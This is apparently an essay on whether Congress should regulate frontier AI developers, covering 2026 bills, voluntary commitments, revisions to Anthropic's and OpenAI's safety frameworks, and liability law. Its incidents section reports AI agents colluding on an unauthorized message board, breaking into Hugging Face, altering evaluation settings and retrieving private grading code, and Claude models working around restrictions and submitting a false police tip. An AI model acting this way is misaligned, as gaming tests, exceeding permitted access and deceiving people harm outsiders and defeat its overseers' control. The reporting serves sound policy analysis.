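# Can Congress Govern Frontier AI Developers That Fail to Regulate Themselves?

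## Frontier developers, Congress and the law as it stands

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. The companies that train them are known as frontier developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, put their number at roughly five in June. In the United States these companies largely decide for themselves how to test a new model for dangerous abilities and whether it is safe enough to release. Congress could regulate those decisions by law, but had not done so as of early December 2026.

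Before Washington turned against regulation, OpenAI itself argued for licensing frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, reopened the debate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, dates a "remarkable shift" from that announcement. He writes that the change of tone was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws.

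### Models, developers and harms

A statute that regulates "the most capable models" needs a test for identifying them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that supplies much of the vocabulary used here, bases its test on the amount of computation used in training. The bill defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, produces many kinds of output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including any later training that adjusts the finished model. A company can measure computation before anyone knows what the model can do, but computation is only a stand-in for capability, so the threshold may miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones.

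The bill then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer had revenues above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The bill gives very large developers the heaviest duties.

The harms in question are also narrower than the general worry about AI. Most of the bills aim at catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to come about in one of these ways:

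- **Weapons assistance.** The model gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- **Cyberattack or other crime without a human in charge.** The model, with no meaningful human oversight, attacks computer systems or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Loss of control.** The model evades the control of its developer or user.

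A model does not create catastrophic risk under the bill by repeating information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as a million small frauds. The definition also excludes job losses and the effects of chatbots on children, which Congress has taken up in other proposals. The bill allows some catastrophic risk. A developer meets its standard when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

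The bill also has a second, lower category, the critical safety incident. Developers would have to report these incidents to the government, so that it can learn of problems before 50 people die. They include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy), loss of control over the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

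### Who makes the rules, and what follows when a company breaks them

Under self-regulation, the company writes the rule, applies it and checks its own compliance. The usual instruments are the safety framework and the transparency report. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A transparency report, also called a model card or system card, is released with a model and describes its capabilities, limits and test results. A company that breaks its own rule may lose customers, staff or reputation, but it pays no fine and can rewrite the rule. The same is true of promises that companies make together, such as the Joint Commitment, a nonbinding safety accord that six companies signed with the White House on September 29, 2026.

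The president and federal agencies can act without a new vote in Congress. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. An order like this directs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where an existing statute gives the president that power. The administration relied on export-control law in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models out of public access. The penalty for defying an executive rule can therefore be severe, but a company may have trouble finding out what the rule is, and the next president can revoke it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the outcome as de facto licensing, meaning that a developer in practice needs the government's approval before it releases a model. It objects that the president took this control in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.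 Five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in an August letter (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The think tank and the senators are opponents of the administration, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also call its current approach licensing in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a survey in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

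So far, only state legislators have enacted binding laws specifically for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois each have one, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, groups their contents under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California moved first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews that law's first year for the Carnegie Endowment. The law relies partly on self-regulation, since each developer writes its own safety framework, but the developer must follow the framework once it is published, and the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can override such state laws (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President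 or Agency Can Erase State AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Congress can override them through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

A federal statute must pass both houses of Congress and ordinarily needs the president's signature. It applies in every state, carries whatever penalties Congress writes into it, and stays in force until a later Congress changes it.

No federal statute yet governs frontier AI safety as such. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, from which the FRONTIER Act borrows its definition of AI, organizes federal research but imposes no safety duties on developers. General laws on exports, computer crime or negligence apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, eleven AI bills had come out of committee and none had reached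 the House floor. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the November elections essentially gone. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills "on the table", none of which had become law.

### What Congress can do

Congress can legislate, fund, investigate and delegate. Its power to legislate here rests mainly on its constitutional authority over interstate and foreign commerce, which is why that phrase recurs throughout the FRONTIER Act. One House draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the money itself would have to come through a separate spending law. Congress investigates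 through letters, hearings and subpoenas, which create no rules but can force facts into the open. In the first week of December, for example, both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips reaching China. When Congress delegates, it sets the goal in a statute and leaves the technical detail to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess whether a developer has reduced its risks enough. The Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules and take public comment, as is ordinary federal procedure, and would review the framework rules at least once a year. Congress can also limit the powers it delegates. Under this bill the agency could raise the 10^26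 threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

### The main federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in draft on June 4, 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* places frontier models and CAISI in the draft's first title. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that other parts dealt with content moderation and disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI. The proposal to preempt state laws for three years, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), drew the most criticism. Trahan's office says on Capitol Releases that, over seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and reworked the frontier provisions into a separate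 bill. They introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors, two from each party, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as a uniform national standard. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry shows it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

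Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Also that month, John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their safety bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI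 panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Anthropic, which the law would regulate, has a proposal of its own. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers, and published it on October 16. As summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft uses the familiar figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But the government could block a model only if the risk were imminent as well as foreseeable, and only if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably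 worse than no bill, since it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the text after similar complaints from safety advocates.

The newest proposals go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September, Senator Adam Schiff had similarly blamed Congress for leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release that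 Targeted News Service carried.

Hashim and colleagues compare these two with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and how much the government must approve. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against federal standards, even before a company uses a model internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on IVOs, but MONITOR would also require approval before any release, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues, who openly favor strong rules, rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. They say its main weakness is that most measures other than emergency orders would take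 effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue those orders, which suspend or restrict a model after a finding of serious danger, almost at once.

In the table's status column, an outline or discussion draft is a text that members circulate for comment, and neither chamber can vote on it. An introduced bill has a number and has been sent to committee, where most bills stay. Bills lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

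| Proposal | Sponsors | Date (2026) | Status | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), leads | June 4 | Discussion draft; frontier parts moved to the FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks and outside verification; a statutory basis for CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | July: Obernolte, Trahan and four others. Revision: Trahan | July 23; revised November | July text sent to committee; revised text not law | Published frameworks, audits, IVO assessments, incident reports; the revision has a power to block models |
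| Senate duty-of-care draft | Senate negotiators | September | Draft, known from press reports | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None in Congress; written by the company | October 16 (published by Politico) | Company proposal, under revision | Registered evaluators; narrow power to block models |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Outline November 19; draft by December 4 | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; federal safety standards |
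| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | December 3 | Introduced | Licensing: approval before release |

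## What companies promised and what they did

Self-regulation in frontier AI relies on conditional promises. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance and tests each new model for it. The developer promises to add particular safeguards if a model has that ability, and to wait if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic (2026) calls these promises "if-then" commitments, and it built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around them in September 2023.

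That policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Ordinary models of the time needed ASL-2 protections. A model able to help people create dangerous biological or chemical weapons needed ASL-3, which meant stronger defenses against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it had trouble specifying safeguards for models several generations away. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures.

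A company has its own reasons to make such a promise. Anthropic hoped that a launch requirement would push its staff to build safeguards faster, that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model crossing a threshold would give governments evidence to act on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how hiring encourages rivals to copy a practice. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

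The scheme fails if the tests cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold, or if the company will not accept a delay while its competitors continue.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a joint set of promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They undertook to:

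- attack their own models in search of flaws, with outside help (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- label AI-made audio and images
- report their models' abilities and limits
- study risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would keep to these terms until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Nobody had the job of checking.

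*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined two years later whether the companies had kept their promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the original text, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if a public document showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

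The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, IBM 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50.0%, and Cohere about 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 36.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the company scores reported beside it. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a program to detect insider threats. The companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities,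 and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights, so some companies may have scored zero on commitments they kept. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they did not make any. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The scores also don't measure whether signing changed what a company did. The six members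 of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else, but they may be the companies that would have done most of this without signing.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to the if-then model. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep that model's risks below them.

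Compliance with the promise to publish a framework is easy to check, and it is incomplete. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published one as of June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also calls on the French signatory Mistral to publish a full framework. Elon Musk's xAI kept the promise to publish, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and they judged its thresholds effectively non-binding.

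### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, based on evidence that included survey answers from five of the companies. The institute averaged their grades. The table below shows four of these areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

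| Company | Overall (winter 2025 grade) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (C+) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (C+) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (C) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (D) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (D) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (D-) | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (D) | D- | D | F | F |
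| DeepSeek | F (D) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (not graded) | F | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that five American developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. They also found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

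Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

The letter grades deserve some caution. The institute has long campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI work, and the panel includes well-known advocates of regulation. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, and on another for answering the institute's survey. A panel with other priorities might well give Anthropic a B or a D. The finding about pause pledges is much more reliable, because anyone can check it by comparing the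 old and new texts.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case. The company keeps a public log of changes, and by July 2026 it had issued nine versions. In its first annual review, in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests could not establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" that the policy mentioned, a margin for catching a danger before a larger model reached it. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Few companies publish a list of their own lapses, but a company bound by a statutory deadline could not have extended it on its own after missing it.

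| Version | Date | What it loosened | What it tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Clearer wording; a promise to track compliance better |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | | A new threshold for models that help state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral pledge to pause; the strictest safeguards became recommendations to the whole industry | Risk Reports every three to six months; public safety goals; outside review in some cases |
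| 3.2 | April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |

The narrowing in version 2.2 came in the same month Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified terms and thresholds. Version 3.4 has been in force since July 8, 2026.

Version 3.0 was by far the largest change to Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set safeguards for each capability level that would keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet them. Firstpost reported that the company said it would "no longer abide by" that commitment and blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

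Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. It says that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It keeps some stronger commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are matching them.

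Anthropic added two practical reasons. First, the tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the outcome was ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. Second, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

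The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some now considered safety commitments from any AI company worthless. The Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to change course if rivals did not make similar commitments. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

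I think the critics have the better of this as far as trust is concerned, whatever one makes of the strategy.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before that point. Its strategic argument may still be right, in which case no developer can be expected to keep such a pledge alone.

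One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence having met the older version of this threshold. On November 9, it published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for its stock offering, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this finding on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress.

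Under Version 3.0, Anthropic responds to this threshold by researching better security, keeping central logs of AI development work and using AI to search them for problems, and having outsiders review its Risk Reports. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

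OpenAI made a similar move earlier, in the April 2025 second version of its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. The new version allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides for itself whether these conditions are met. The same version dropped persuasion from the list of abilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework. It was stricter in other ways, requiring reports on whether safeguards were good enough and opening research into newer dangers, such as models that hide their abilities during tests.

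### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment of September 29, 2026 was an attempt to standardize some of these practices across its six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

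The four points, as set out in Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, are these:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and works to stop them from hacking into other systems.
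- **An internal team.** The people who watch over the models have enough authority to do so.
- **Outside audits.** Independent auditors assess the company's models and controls.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews reports on the controls.

The September text had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the SI Force agreed on some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By December 31 each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.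 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was only a start.

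Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He saw the accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though one that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Wang and colleagues had complained that the 2023 commitments were vague and that no one could verify them. The accord improves on those commitments in one respect, because an outsider can find out on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the auditor has the access and independence to discover anything.

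### When a broken promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads someone. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

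The FTC has used this rule for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such charges in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. One weakness of this approach is that the FTC usually responds to a first deception by obtaining an order telling the company to stop, and large fines follow only if the company disobeys it.

If a developer falsely announces that it tested a model for bioweapons risk before release, the FTC would have a good deception case, provided customers cared about the testing. A developer faces much less legal risk if it says only that it "aims" to test its models and then fails to, or if it openly changes its policy before acting on the change. Anthropic announced the end of its pause pledge and describes its new safety goals as "not hard commitments", so a deception claim over the policy change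 itself would probably fail. Consumer law also does little for a bystander who never bought the product or read the safety framework.

Investors have stronger rights because the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving intent. Anthropic's November statement about its research threshold therefore carries legal weight that a blog post would not. But the law compensates investors for losses on their shares, which may have little to do with the harm a model does to anyone else.

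California's SB 53 fits the problem best. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. At the federal level, much depends on whether agencies want to act. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

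### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code.

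OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but it may have had earlier warnings. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before and that the company ignored them. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

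The Medicare case took much longer to come out. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

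Anthropic published its own account on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

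In one of the cases, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police also called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These events show that both companies lost control of where their models could act, and that outsiders sometimes waited months to hear about it. Reporting laws cover some serious incidents, but the owner of a website that an AI agent has entered still depends heavily on the developer to notice and tell them. None of the events came near a catastrophe as the federal bills define it, and they do not show that the companies' safeguards against bioweapons failed.

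The agents at Hugging Face were in a test, and Anthropic's cases arose in tests and internal work. A company's decision about public release offers no protection in those settings. The reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*, using evidence gathered before the July break-in, had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before deploying it widely within the company, rather than afterward.

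### What the companies did without a law

The voluntary system has also produced real safeguards. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It began using them in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost, and some other companies have built similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of the first RSP. California, New York and the European Union later wrote the same basic idea into law. Without the companies' frameworks, legislators would have had less to work from.

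Some of the newer, softer goals have also produced results. Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on October 6. The comparison covered reward programs that ran from April to September, and Anthropic did the grading. The company has also published long assessments of its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to ways its reasoning could be wrong, including the chance that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Amodei says that evaluators with employee-like access have begun work inside Anthropic, which no federal law requires.

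Then, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This went further than any company's position in the summer, when none had offered to pause first. At that time, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, but only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

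Anthropic has now been the first to pause release and will likely lose revenue as a result, which is evidence against the view that companies never give up money for safety. However, the pause does not cover all development, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the 2026 incidents happened in tests and internal work rather than through products on general release. In the same essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would also bind his competitors. It would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI may be used to improve itself.

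## When a legislature should step in

A broken safety promise does not by itself justify a law, because laws have drawbacks and legislators make mistakes too. The case for intervention requires both that frontier developers have lasting reasons to take more risk than the public would accept and that a law would do better in practice. Supporters of intervention mostly argue for the first claim, while critics mostly attack the second.

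### Harm to outsiders and the race between companies

A developer and its customers can each walk away from a deal, but a person killed in an attack that a model helped to plan never had that choice. The developer can lose at most its assets and its reputation, so a disaster that costs the world a trillion dollars would cost the company far less. Economists call the cost that falls on others an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

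The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), although they think a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intentions is speculative. They write that unsafe races were common in American industry because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and that a race ends once regulation makes each company bear those costs. In their modern example, self-driving cars, Waymo deployed cautiously and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and fell behind. Market pressure was not the only cause, since Cruise also lost its license, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of the reason it fell behind Waymo.

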